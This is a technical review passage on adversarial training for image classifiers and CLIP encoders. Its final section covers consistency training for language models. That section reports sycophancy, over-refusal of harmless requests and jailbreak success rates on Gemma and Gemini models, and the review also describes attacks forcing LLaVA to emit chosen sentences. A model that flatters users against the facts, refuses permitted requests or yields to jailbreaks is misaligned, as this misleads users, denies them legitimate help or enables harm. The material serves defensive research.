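Waseda and colleagues compared AR-AT with other defences on two architectures, using the standard $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. In the tables, "reproduced" marks methods they trained themselves, and "copied" marks figures they took from earlier papers. The AR-AT and LBGAT figures are means of five runs. "Averaged" means stochastic weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with an average of weights from many points in training.

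| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.77% | 42.42% | 55.82% | 19.50% | reproduced |
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% | 54.74% | 23.60% | reproduced |
| MART | 82.15% | 47.83% | 54.54% | 26.04% | reproduced |
| LBGAT | 85.00% | 48.85% | 65.87% | 23.19% | reproduced |
| ARREST | 86.63% | 46.14% | – | – | copied |
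| AR-AT | 87.82% | 49.02% | 67.51% | 23.38% | own |
| AR-AT, averaged | 86.44% | 50.28% | 67.17% | 24.36% | own |

| WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.06% | 46.26% | 59.83% | 23.94% | reproduced |
| TRADES | 84.33% | 51.75% | 57.61% | 26.88% | reproduced |
| MART | 86.10% | 49.11% | 57.75% | 24.89% | reproduced |
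| LBGAT | 88.19% | 52.56% | 68.17% | 26.92% | reproduced |
| ARREST | 90.24% | 50.20% | 73.05% | 24.32% | copied |
| AWP | 85.57% | 54.04% | 60.38% | 28.86% | copied |
| TRADES+AWP+Rand | 86.10% | 57.10% | 64.71% | 30.20% | copied |
| AR-AT | 90.89% | 50.77% | 72.51% | 24.18% | own |
| AR-AT, averaged | 90.06% | 54.03% | 72.37% | 27.31% | own |

AWP (adversarial weight perturbation), which Wu, Xia and Wang proposed in 2020, perturbs the weights as well as the images. At each update it finds adversarial images, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on those images. It computes the training gradient at the shifted weights but applies it to the original ones. Suppose two sets of weights both have a loss of 0.5, and a small shift raises the loss to 0.6 for one and 1.5 for the other. AWP steers training towards the first, where the loss is flatter, and flatter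 solutions tend to keep more of their robustness on new images. The same step works with other losses. TRADES+AWP+Rand adds it to TRADES, along with random noise in the weights.

AR-AT has the highest clean accuracy in three of the four comparisons and ARREST in the fourth, but the method with the highest clean accuracy is usually not the most robust. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, MART is 2.7 points more accurate than AR-AT under AutoAttack but 13.0 points less accurate on clean images. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, TRADES+AWP+Rand is 3.1 points more accurate than averaged AR-AT under AutoAttack but 4.0 points less accurate on clean images.

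ARREST is AR-AT's closest competitor. On the WideResNet, the two methods are within 0.7 points of each other on all four measures when AR-AT does not use averaging. AR-AT is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and ARREST on CIFAR-100. On the ResNet-18, AR-AT leads more clearly, by 1.2 points in clean accuracy and 2.9 points under AutoAttack.

On Imagenette, Waseda and colleagues trained all the competing methods themselves.

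| Imagenette | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.58% | 52.25% |
| TRADES | 79.21% | 53.98% |
| MART | 84.07% | 59.89% |
| LBGAT, lowered learning rate | 80.80% | 50.42% |
| AR-AT | 88.66% | 59.28% |

AR-AT is again the most accurate on clean images, by 4.1 points. MART leads by 0.6 points under AutoAttack, but this is too small to mean much because, with 3,925 evaluation images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

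### Combining clean and robust accuracy in one score

Waseda et al. and Suzuki et al. both rank methods by the sum of clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, averaged AR-AT scores 144.09 and TRADES+AWP+Rand scores 143.20. An undefended network can score higher on this sum than an adversarially trained one. A ResNet-18 with standard training can reach 76.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, so its sum is at least 76.7, while the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the first table has a sum of 75.32.

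The sum has a practical interpretation. If attackers alter a share $p$ of the inputs, a network with clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$ has an expected accuracy of

$$(1-p)\,C + p\,R.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is half the sum, so ranking by the sum is equivalent to ranking for a setting where half of all inputs are adversarial, a much higher share than most applications would face.

Setting the expected accuracies of averaged AR-AT and TRADES+AWP+Rand equal gives the break-even point:

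$$p = \frac{90.06 - 86.10}{(90.06 - 86.10) + (57.10 - 54.03)} = \frac{3.96}{7.03} \approx 0.56.$$

AR-AT is the better choice if attackers alter fewer than 56% of the inputs. The threshold is 73% for the same comparison on CIFAR-100, and 83% when AR-AT is compared with MART using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

A low $p$ also favours having no defence. Suzuki and colleagues' standard-trained WideResNet has 95.37% clean accuracy and no robustness, and its expected accuracy is higher than averaged AR-AT's when $p$ is below 9%. Averaged AR-AT therefore has the highest expected accuracy of these three networks only when $p$ is between 9% and 56%.

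This calculation weights all errors equally. If an error on an attacked image counts ten times as much as one on a clean image, the range in which AR-AT is best becomes roughly 1% to 11%. The formula also assumes that attackers pick images at random, whereas real attackers would prefer images that are easy to attack or whose misclassification would benefit them.

Wang and colleagues, who proposed RAAT, also report the harmonic mean of clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$, $2CR/(C+R)$. It is zero for a network with no robustness, and a one-point gain raises it more when it comes in the lower of the two accuracies. For averaged AR-AT on CIFAR-10, a point of robust accuracy counts as much as $(90.06/54.03)^2 \approx 2.8$ points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy is lower, it counts as much as seven points of clean accuracy.

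Suzuki and colleagues propose a third measure, ARDist. They plot the clean and robust accuracy of 23 methods on CIFAR-10, including their own, fit a cubic curve through the points and measure how far each method lies from the curve. Near 85% clean accuracy the curve is almost flat, so ARDist mainly rewards robustness. Near 90% it falls by more than four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy, so ARDist mainly rewards clean accuracy. This change in slope explains why ARREST and LBGAT have almost the same sum of clean and robust accuracy (140.44 and 140.40) but clearly different ARDist values (3.52 and 2.71). The steep part of the curve depends on a few older methods with clean accuracy of 90% or more and robust accuracy below 40%.

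| Score on CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AR-AT, averaged | TRADES+AWP+Rand |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 144.1 | 143.2 |
| Harmonic mean | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| ARDist | 5.3 | 5.4 |

The two methods perform so similarly that their ranking depends on which score is used. A paper that claims the best trade-off for a method should therefore report both clean and robust accuracy.

### Comparing methods at equal robustness

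It is fairer to adjust one method until its robust accuracy matches the other's, and then compare their clean accuracy. Waseda and colleagues provide the data for this, using a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. They varied the perturbation budget used in training, which moves a method along its own trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
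|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-AWP | 4/255 | 89.36% | 50.67% |
| TRADES-AWP | 5/255 | 87.76% | 52.63% |
| TRADES-AWP | 6/255 | 86.79% | 53.92% |
| TRADES-AWP | 8/255 | 84.88% | 55.35% |
| LBGAT | 8/255 | 88.28% | 52.49% |
| AR-AT | 8/255 | 90.81% | 51.19% |
| AR-AT | 9/255 | 89.83% | 52.60% |

When both methods train with a perturbation budget of 8/255, AR-AT's clean accuracy is 5.9 points higher than TRADES-AWP's. When both have a robust accuracy of about 52.6%, the gap is only 2.1 points. About two thirds of the 5.9-point gap therefore comes from where each method's default settings place it on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and the rest is a real improvement. At almost the same robust accuracy, LBGAT's clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower than AR-AT's.

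Averaged AR-AT has 54.03% robust accuracy, close to the 53.92% of TRADES-AWP at 6/255, and its clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher. But weight averaging might improve TRADES-AWP too. (AR-AT's robust accuracy at the default budget is 51.19% here, while another table in the paper gives 50.77% alongside the same clean accuracy. The difference is small compared with the gains discussed.)

### How much the baseline matters

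Three papers report results for ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 with the same budget, and their figures differ considerably.

| Plain adversarial training, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-AT paper | 83.77% | 42.42% | 55.82% | 19.50% |
| ARREST paper | 84.71% | 44.19% | – | – |
| RAAT paper | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |

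On CIFAR-10, AR-AT is 6.6 points more robust than the baseline in its own paper but only 2.3 points more robust than the baseline in the RAAT paper. On CIFAR-100, it is 3.9 points more robust than the first baseline but 1.6 points less robust than the second. Its gains in clean accuracy are similar against either baseline, at 4.1 or 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.7 or 11.0 points on CIFAR-100.

Robust overfitting, which often starts after the learning rate is first cut, probably explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues train for 110 epochs, first cut the learning rate at epoch 100, and evaluate the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10. They use the same schedule for all their baselines. Waseda and colleagues train AR-AT for 100 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 75, which leaves 25 epochs for overfitting. They don't mention selecting a checkpoint in their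 training details. They use separate code for each baseline, mostly with its default settings.

Selecting checkpoints strengthens the baseline in the RAAT paper, but it may make the comparison unfair to AR-AT, which could benefit from the same selection. If Wang and colleagues selected checkpoints on the test images, their figures would be slightly too high.

Weight averaging makes the comparison more even because it reduces robust overfitting in both methods. For ordinary adversarial training with weight averaging, Wang and colleagues list 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 57.26% and 25.83% on CIFAR-100. These results are for a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 that applies normalisation and activation before each convolution. AR-AT with weight averaging is 2.9 percentage points more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.4 points more robust.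 On CIFAR-100, it is 9.9 points more accurate on clean images but 1.5 points less robust.

Averaging alone also improves other methods substantially. In Waseda and colleagues' WideResNet comparison, averaging raised NuAT2's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.27% to 54.76% and its clean accuracy from 84.76% to 86.32%. AR-AT's robust accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 50.77% to 54.03%. Comparing averaged AR-AT with competitors that do not use averaging therefore credits the penalty with gains that come from averaging.

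The MART baseline on the WideResNet also looks weak. In the AR-AT paper, MART's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls from 26.04% with a ResNet-18 to 24.89% with the much larger WideResNet. In the RAAT paper, it rises from 25.00% with a ResNet-18 to 27.97% with a WideResNet-28-10. On CIFAR-10, Suzuki and colleagues measured 50.98% robust accuracy for a released MART network, compared with 49.11% in the reproduction by Waseda and colleagues. The released network had lower clean accuracy (83.62% compared with 86.10%), so the difference partly reflects a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

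#### Results for the $L_2$ budget

Waseda and colleagues also trained AR-AT for an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. They compared a ResNet-18 trained with AR-AT to a PreActResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, so the architectures do not match. Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 throughout and a budget of 128/255, almost exactly 0.5.

| $L_2$ training | Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
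|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, AR-AT paper | PreActResNet-18 | 88.91% | 65.93% | 60.50% | 35.27% |
| AR-AT | ResNet-18 | 92.10% | 68.25% | 73.86% | 37.92% |
| Adversarial training, RAAT paper | ResNet-18 | 87.76% | 66.36% | 65.00% | 39.27% |
| RAAT | ResNet-18 | 89.17% | 67.95% | 66.12% | 40.25% |

Compared with the matching architecture from the RAAT paper, AR-AT gains 4.3 points in clean accuracy and 1.9 points in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it gains 8.9 points in clean accuracy but loses 1.4 points in robust accuracy. The results for the $L_\infty$ budget follow the same pattern, so it is less likely to be an accident of one baseline run.

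### RAAT and the choice of attack

RAAT penalises changes in predictions instead of features, and its gains are much smaller than AR-AT's. Wang and colleagues trained every method in this table on a ResNet-18, and each figure is the mean of three runs.

| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
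|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% | 46.32% | 17.07% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% | 55.39% | 24.51% | 46.75% | 16.60% |
| MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 49.83% | 25.00% | 39.70% | 17.18% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% | 46.54% | 17.60% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% | 46.77% | 17.88% |
| RAAT++ | 79.70% | 47.50% | 53.12% | 25.32% | 41.69% | 17.21% |

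RAAT improves on ordinary adversarial training by 0.5 to 2.0 points in clean accuracy and by 0.6 to 1.2 points under AutoAttack. It also beats Cons-AT under AutoAttack by 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three datasets, and this consistency is some evidence of a real benefit. With a WideResNet-28-10, RAAT is again more robust than Cons-AT on all three datasets, but its clean accuracy is nearly a point lower on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

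With the same architecture, AR-AT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 4.1 points higher on clean images and 1.1 points higher under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 9.0 points higher, but its robust accuracy is 2.3 points lower. The results being compared come from separate papers with different schedules and code, so only the large differences in clean accuracy are dependable.

The gains that Wang and colleagues report depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the relative improvement over the best of the four baselines is 4.60% (2.3 percentage points) under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.46% (0.2 points) under AutoAttack. These figures come from different networks. RAAT++ has the best result under Carlini-Wagner but only 79.70% clean accuracy, while RAAT has the best results on clean images and under AutoAttack.

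The comparison is clearer when each method is measured against its own starting point, which is ordinary adversarial training for RAAT and MART for RAAT++. The table includes ARREST, using the results that Suzuki and colleagues report for several attacks. All gains are in percentage points, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | RAAT over adversarial training | RAAT++ over MART | ARREST over adversarial training |
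|---|---|---|---|
| Short PGD (7 or 10 steps) | +2.7 | +1.3 | +2.7 |
| Longer PGD | +3.2 | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | +2.6 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| AutoAttack | +1.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 |

RAAT loses more than half of its Carlini-Wagner gain under AutoAttack, and RAAT++ loses almost three quarters. Some of the apparent improvement is therefore resistance to a particular attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a perturbation that raises the highest wrong logit above the true one, and training may make that search harder without removing the adversarial examples.

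ARREST's gain is more stable across attacks, so it is more likely to reflect real robustness. On a WideResNet-34-10, it is 6.6 points under Carlini-Wagner and 6.2 under AutoAttack, although most of the gain comes from fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger method that already uses weight averaging. With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 0.8 and 0.5 points respectively. Ordinary adversarial training with weight averaging did surprisingly well. Its mean of clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.7%, the third highest of twelve methods and half a point below the best.

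### More data and larger networks

The largest gains in robustness have come from more training data and larger networks. The leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, from a 2024 paper, is a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Averaged AR-AT on a WideResNet-34-10 is 3.6 points lower in clean accuracy and 19.7 points lower under AutoAttack. The leading CIFAR-100 entry, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% under AutoAttack. Averaged AR-AT is 2.9 points lower in clean accuracy and 15.4 points lower under AutoAttack.

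A copy of the CIFAR-10 list on Nicholas Carlini's website includes older entries with networks about as large as those used for AR-AT, which makes it possible to separate the effect of data from that of network size.

| Network and training | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, AR-AT | none | 87.82% | 49.02% |
| PreActResNet-18, synthetic data | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.50% |
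| WideResNet-34-10, AR-AT, averaged | none | 90.06% | 54.03% |
| WideResNet-34-10, synthetic data | 10 million synthetic | 86.68% | 60.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10, AWP | extra data | 88.25% | 60.04% |

The two small networks give the most informative comparison because their clean accuracy differs by only half a point. The network trained with synthetic images is 9.5 points more robust. Its training recipe also differs in other ways, so the images may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is much larger than AR-AT's lead over any well-trained baseline.

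Training with an invariance penalty takes far less computation than training on hundreds of millions of extra images. Waseda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with AR-AT in about two hours and a WideResNet-34-10 in about ten, using NVIDIA A100 processors. Training on that many images may be impractical for someone with a small computing budget. A team that can train on them would need to know whether the penalty still helps when combined with the extra data.

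ARREST provides some evidence that gains over adversarial training persist when extra data is used. Suzuki and colleagues added unlabelled images, to which an earlier study had assigned provisional labels, and compared ARREST with RST, which uses standard adversarial training on such images. ARREST had 93.17% clean accuracy and 55.73% under AutoAttack, compared with 91.62% and 54.81% for RST. These gains of 1.6 and 0.9 points were smaller than the 3.1 and 6.2 points ARREST gained over adversarial training on the WideResNet without the extra images, so the benefit appears to shrink when more data is available. The experiment tested the complete method, so it cannot show how much the feature penalty contributed.

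The choice of baseline matters here too. Nicholas Carlini's website lists the network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 paper that supplied these images, at 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy. ARREST's clean accuracy is 3.5 points higher, and its robust accuracy is 3.8 points lower.

The networks at the top of the leaderboard also have less clean accuracy left to recover. The leading CIFAR-10 network is only 1.7 points less accurate on clean images than the much smaller WideResNet that Suzuki and colleagues trained in the standard way. AR-AT's main benefit is higher clean accuracy, so it could add little on CIFAR-10 unless it also improved robustness. The leading network still loses 20 points of accuracy under attack. A penalty that made the features of attacked images more like those of clean images could reduce this loss, but the results for smaller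 networks give little reason to expect a large reduction.

MeanSparse shows how a feature-level defence can appear to work at this scale. It modifies a finished network by replacing features close to their average value with the average itself, on the reasoning that these small variations contribute little to correct classification but help attacks succeed. On RobustBench, adding MeanSparse to the leading CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack, which uses an approximate gradient for the added operation, then reduced it to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse raised the leading network's AutoAttack accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, and the adaptive attack lowered it to 42.25% on RobustBench. Both final figures are slightly below those of the unmodified networks. MeanSparse is not an invariance penalty, but its results are a good reason to test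 any feature-level defence that reports gains at this scale with an attack designed for that defence.

### Full ImageNet and unfamiliar perturbations

The AR-AT, ARREST and RAAT experiments use networks no larger than a WideResNet-34-10 and images of at most 160 by 160 pixels. Imagenette has only ten easy classes, so it is a weak substitute for full ImageNet, which has 1,000. A penalty that draws different classes together could do more damage with that many classes. AR-AT's gain in clean accuracy is larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which is mildly encouraging, but its advantage in robust accuracy over a well-trained baseline disappears on CIFAR-100.

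The ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues released failed under a longer attack, so adversarial logit pairing is not evidence that invariance penalties work on full ImageNet. That failure is weak evidence about AR-AT, because AR-AT computes its classification loss on attacked images.

Waseda et al. and Wang et al. trained separate networks for the $L_2$ budget, so each network was tested against the kind of attack it had trained on. The $L_2$ results therefore do not measure robustness to unfamiliar perturbations either.

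A direct test would take networks trained for the $L_\infty$ budget and attack them under the $L_2$ budget, or with small shifts and rotations. It should compare AR-AT with adversarial training and TRADES-AWP at similar robust accuracy under the original attack, so that any difference under the new attack would reflect the penalty's effect on how well robustness carries over rather than a different position on the original trade-off.

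## Transformers, image-text encoders and language models

AR-AT's results all come from convolutional networks with batch normalisation. Waseda and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not apply directly to transformers, which use layer normalisation. Most large image encoders and language models are now transformers, so it matters which parts of the design still work in them.

### What carries over from AR-AT

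A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are image patches or fragments of text, and computes a vector for each. Layer normalisation standardises each token's vector using the mean and variance of that vector's own entries. For example, $(1, 3)$ becomes $(-1, 1)$ regardless of what else is in the batch. Clean and attacked inputs therefore cannot distort each other's normalisation statistics, so they don't need separate batch statistics.

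Separate scales and shifts are still possible, and they made ResNets with layer normalisation more robust in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

The stop-gradient and the predictor act on feature vectors, so both can be used in a transformer unchanged. However, the stop-gradient reliably helped AR-AT only with split normalisation, and it might help little on its own.

AR-AT also adjusts the weights of its two classification losses during training. It weights the adversarial loss by the previous epoch's clean training accuracy, and the clean loss by one minus that value. A transformer can use the same rule, because it needs only labels. With a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, this rule gave 52.72% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 50.35% for the best of five fixed settings. With a ResNet-18, it did no better than the best fixed setting.

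The choice of layer is harder to transfer. In a ResNet-18, four choices of late layers all gave between 51.78% and 52.27% accuracy under PGD-20, but Waseda and colleagues say the right layers for a new architecture are unclear.

Like ARREST, the best-known methods for transformers take the reference from a frozen copy of the original model, which avoids most of these questions.

### Robust image encoders

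CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that map their inputs to vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because it works for classes that nobody trained a classifier on. Many systems that answer questions about images, such as LLaVA, pass CLIP's image embeddings to a language model.

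TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) was the first adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP. It applies ordinary adversarial training to the zero-shot classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) identifies two weaknesses in this approach. Training against a fixed list of classes can distort the embeddings of everything else. The loss also depends only on cosine similarity, so it doesn't constrain the embeddings' lengths, even though models like LLaVA use the embeddings without normalising them.

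Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. If $h_{\theta_0}$ is the original image encoder and $h_\theta$ the one in training, the loss for an image $x$ is

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|h_\theta(x') - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2.$$

PGD searches for the allowed image whose embedding lies furthest from the original clean embedding, and training then moves that embedding back.

Taking this maximum also constrains the student's clean feature, which matching a frozen teacher on a single attacked input does not. In the earlier one-weight example, the student matched its teacher on one attacked input while its clean feature drifted from 2 to 4. FARE can penalise this drift because the clean image is itself an allowed choice of $x'$, and its feature would lie 2 away from the target. If the true maximum is $L$, the student's clean and attacked embeddings both lie within $\sqrt{L}$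 of the target, so they are at most $2\sqrt{L}$ apart. In practice, PGD only approximates the maximum.

Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that small changes to an embedding have little effect on zero-shot classification. If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is within distance 1 of it, the cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 0.2.

Fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder on ImageNet for two epochs took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The table gives zero-shot accuracy under the two gradient attacks from AutoAttack that use automatic step sizes. The budget in the first column is the one used in training.

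| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

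On the 13 other datasets, FARE lost 6.1 points of clean accuracy at the smaller training budget and 12.0 at the larger one. TeCoA lost about seven points more in each case. Even at the smaller budget, FARE's clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4% on the satellite photographs of EuroSAT, but by only 0.7 points on ImageNet. FARE seems to preserve embeddings best for images like those used in fine-tuning.

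FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA in the last column comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue images. Both encoders score 50.0% on clean PCAM images, which is chance. Under attack, FARE scores 50.2% and TeCoA 44.0%, so FARE's stability raises its average even though it cannot classify these images. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. The better argument for FARE is that it has higher clean accuracy at similar robustness.

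The encoder can also replace the original inside LLaVA without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force LLaVA to output each of six chosen sentences on 25 images, with a budget of 4/255. The attack always succeeded with the original encoder and never with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

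Attacks that only tried to make the captions worse were much more effective. On COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, LLaVA's score for agreement with human captions fell from 102.4 to 40.9 at 4/255. With the original encoder, it fell from 115.5 to 3.1. Preventing an attacker from dictating the output is therefore much easier than keeping the output accurate.

### Later methods for CLIP

*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) replaced FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity and its frozen reference with a stop-gradient. Its loss averages two terms, one that moves the attacked embedding towards the clean one and one that moves the clean embedding towards the attacked one. Hossain and Imteaj credit the stop-gradient with preventing collapse. However, the loss contains no predictor, and SimSiam collapsed without one despite its stop-gradient. Sim-CLIP more likely avoids collapse because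 it starts from a trained encoder and fine-tunes it for only two epochs at a low learning rate.

Sim-CLIP reports better results than FARE, but its attack appears to be weaker than the one Schlarmann and colleagues used. On COCO with a perturbation budget of 4/255, LLaVA scored 90.3 with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE, both trained at that budget. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 40.9 for FARE in the corresponding test. Sim-CLIP's seven-point lead is small compared with the gap between the two FARE scores, and a stronger attack could remove that lead.

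Later research has moved towards combining objectives. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on images from the web and attacks them by raising CLIP's original training loss, which compares images with texts. These attacks can distort the image embeddings badly, so the method, AdvFLYP, penalises large shifts in the embeddings as well as changes in the logits. This feature penalty helped preserve zero-shot accuracy. An earlier method, PMG-AFT, benefited only from the logit penalty, so the value of a feature penalty may depend on the attack used in training. In AdvFLYP's comparison over 14 datasets, FARE's average clean accuracy was 59.45%, against 62.03% for the original CLIP.

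CARE, the most recent of these methods, trains two encoders at once, one like TeCoA and one like FARE. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* that the first kind does well on the classes it has seen, while the second transfers better to new ones. CARE adds a term to each encoder's loss that aligns it with the other on clean images. The TeCoA-like encoder matches the other's embeddings, and the FARE-like encoder matches the other's logits. After every step, CARE moves a third encoder slightly towards a weighted average of the two, and only this third encoder is used after training.

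Averaging weights works only if the two encoders stay close together. Nguyen and colleagues prove that for small differences $\Delta\theta$ between the encoders' weights, the added terms produce a gradient $H\Delta\theta$, which pulls the encoders towards each other. $H$ describes how the clean outputs respond to the weights, so weight differences that don't affect the clean outputs produce no pull. The encoders can still drift apart in how they handle attacked images, and some of that drift is intended because each encoder is supposed to specialise. Nguyen and colleagues report that the merged encoder outperforms the individually trained ones on classification and on tasks that combine images and text.

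All these methods protect only the image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP also needs a robust text encoder. Characters are discrete and cannot be changed by 8/255 as pixel values can, so text requires a different definition of a small change.

### Activation Consistency Training

For language models, the most direct counterpart of the invariance penalty sets no limit on the size of the change to the input. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of prompts, each consisting of a plain request and the same request with manipulative text added. The added text may state that the user prefers a wrong answer, which tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. It may also be a jailbreak, text meant to make the model carry out a harmful request it would normally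 refuse.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Let $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ be that vector at token $t$ after layer $l$ for the plain prompt $p$, and let $p'$ be the altered prompt. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p') - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p)\big)\big\|^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training. The plain side is constant twice over, since $\theta_0$ never changes and the stop-gradient would block its gradient anyway. ACT is therefore closer to FARE than to AR-AT, whose target moves as the network trains.

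Unlike the pixels of two images, the tokens of two prompts with different lengths do not line up one to one. Training on all positions made the models behave erratically, so Irpan and colleagues apply the loss only to the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. The activations at these tokens still differ because, in a transformer, they also depend on earlier tokens. If the manipulative text comes last, the shared run may contain little more than the end-of-prompt marker.

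#### The patching test

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a suggested wrong answer in the prompt. As the model processed the prompt, they overwrote its activations at every layer and prompt position with those from the same prompt without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the intervention. Overwriting activations at a single layer gave 65%.

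The 86% figure is about as high as it could be. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of the plain questions correctly. If its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it would pick the suggested one 13% of the time by chance even if it ignored the suggestion. Patching removed almost all the sycophancy in this test, but it requires the plain prompt, which a deployed model does not have. After ACT, the same model avoided the suggestion 64.0% of the time, so training gained about 15 points, compared with 37 for patching.

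#### Activations or outputs

Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on outputs instead. The model first answers the plain prompt and then learns to give the same answer to the altered one. Irpan and colleagues compared ACT and BCT on five models. Each table cell gives the percentages for the untrained model, ACT and BCT, in that order.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided | ClearHarm jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
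|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 | 95.2 / 93.3 / 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 | 93.3 / 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 | 98.1 / 100.0 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 | 97.1 / 100.0 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 | 98.1 / 95.2 / 73.1 |

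The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, but BCT stopped far more jailbreaks on every model. BCT also led to more refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful, especially with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this difference depends on the settings, since milder versions of BCT led to fewer refusals but were somewhat less safe. The last column is based on only 105 requests per model.

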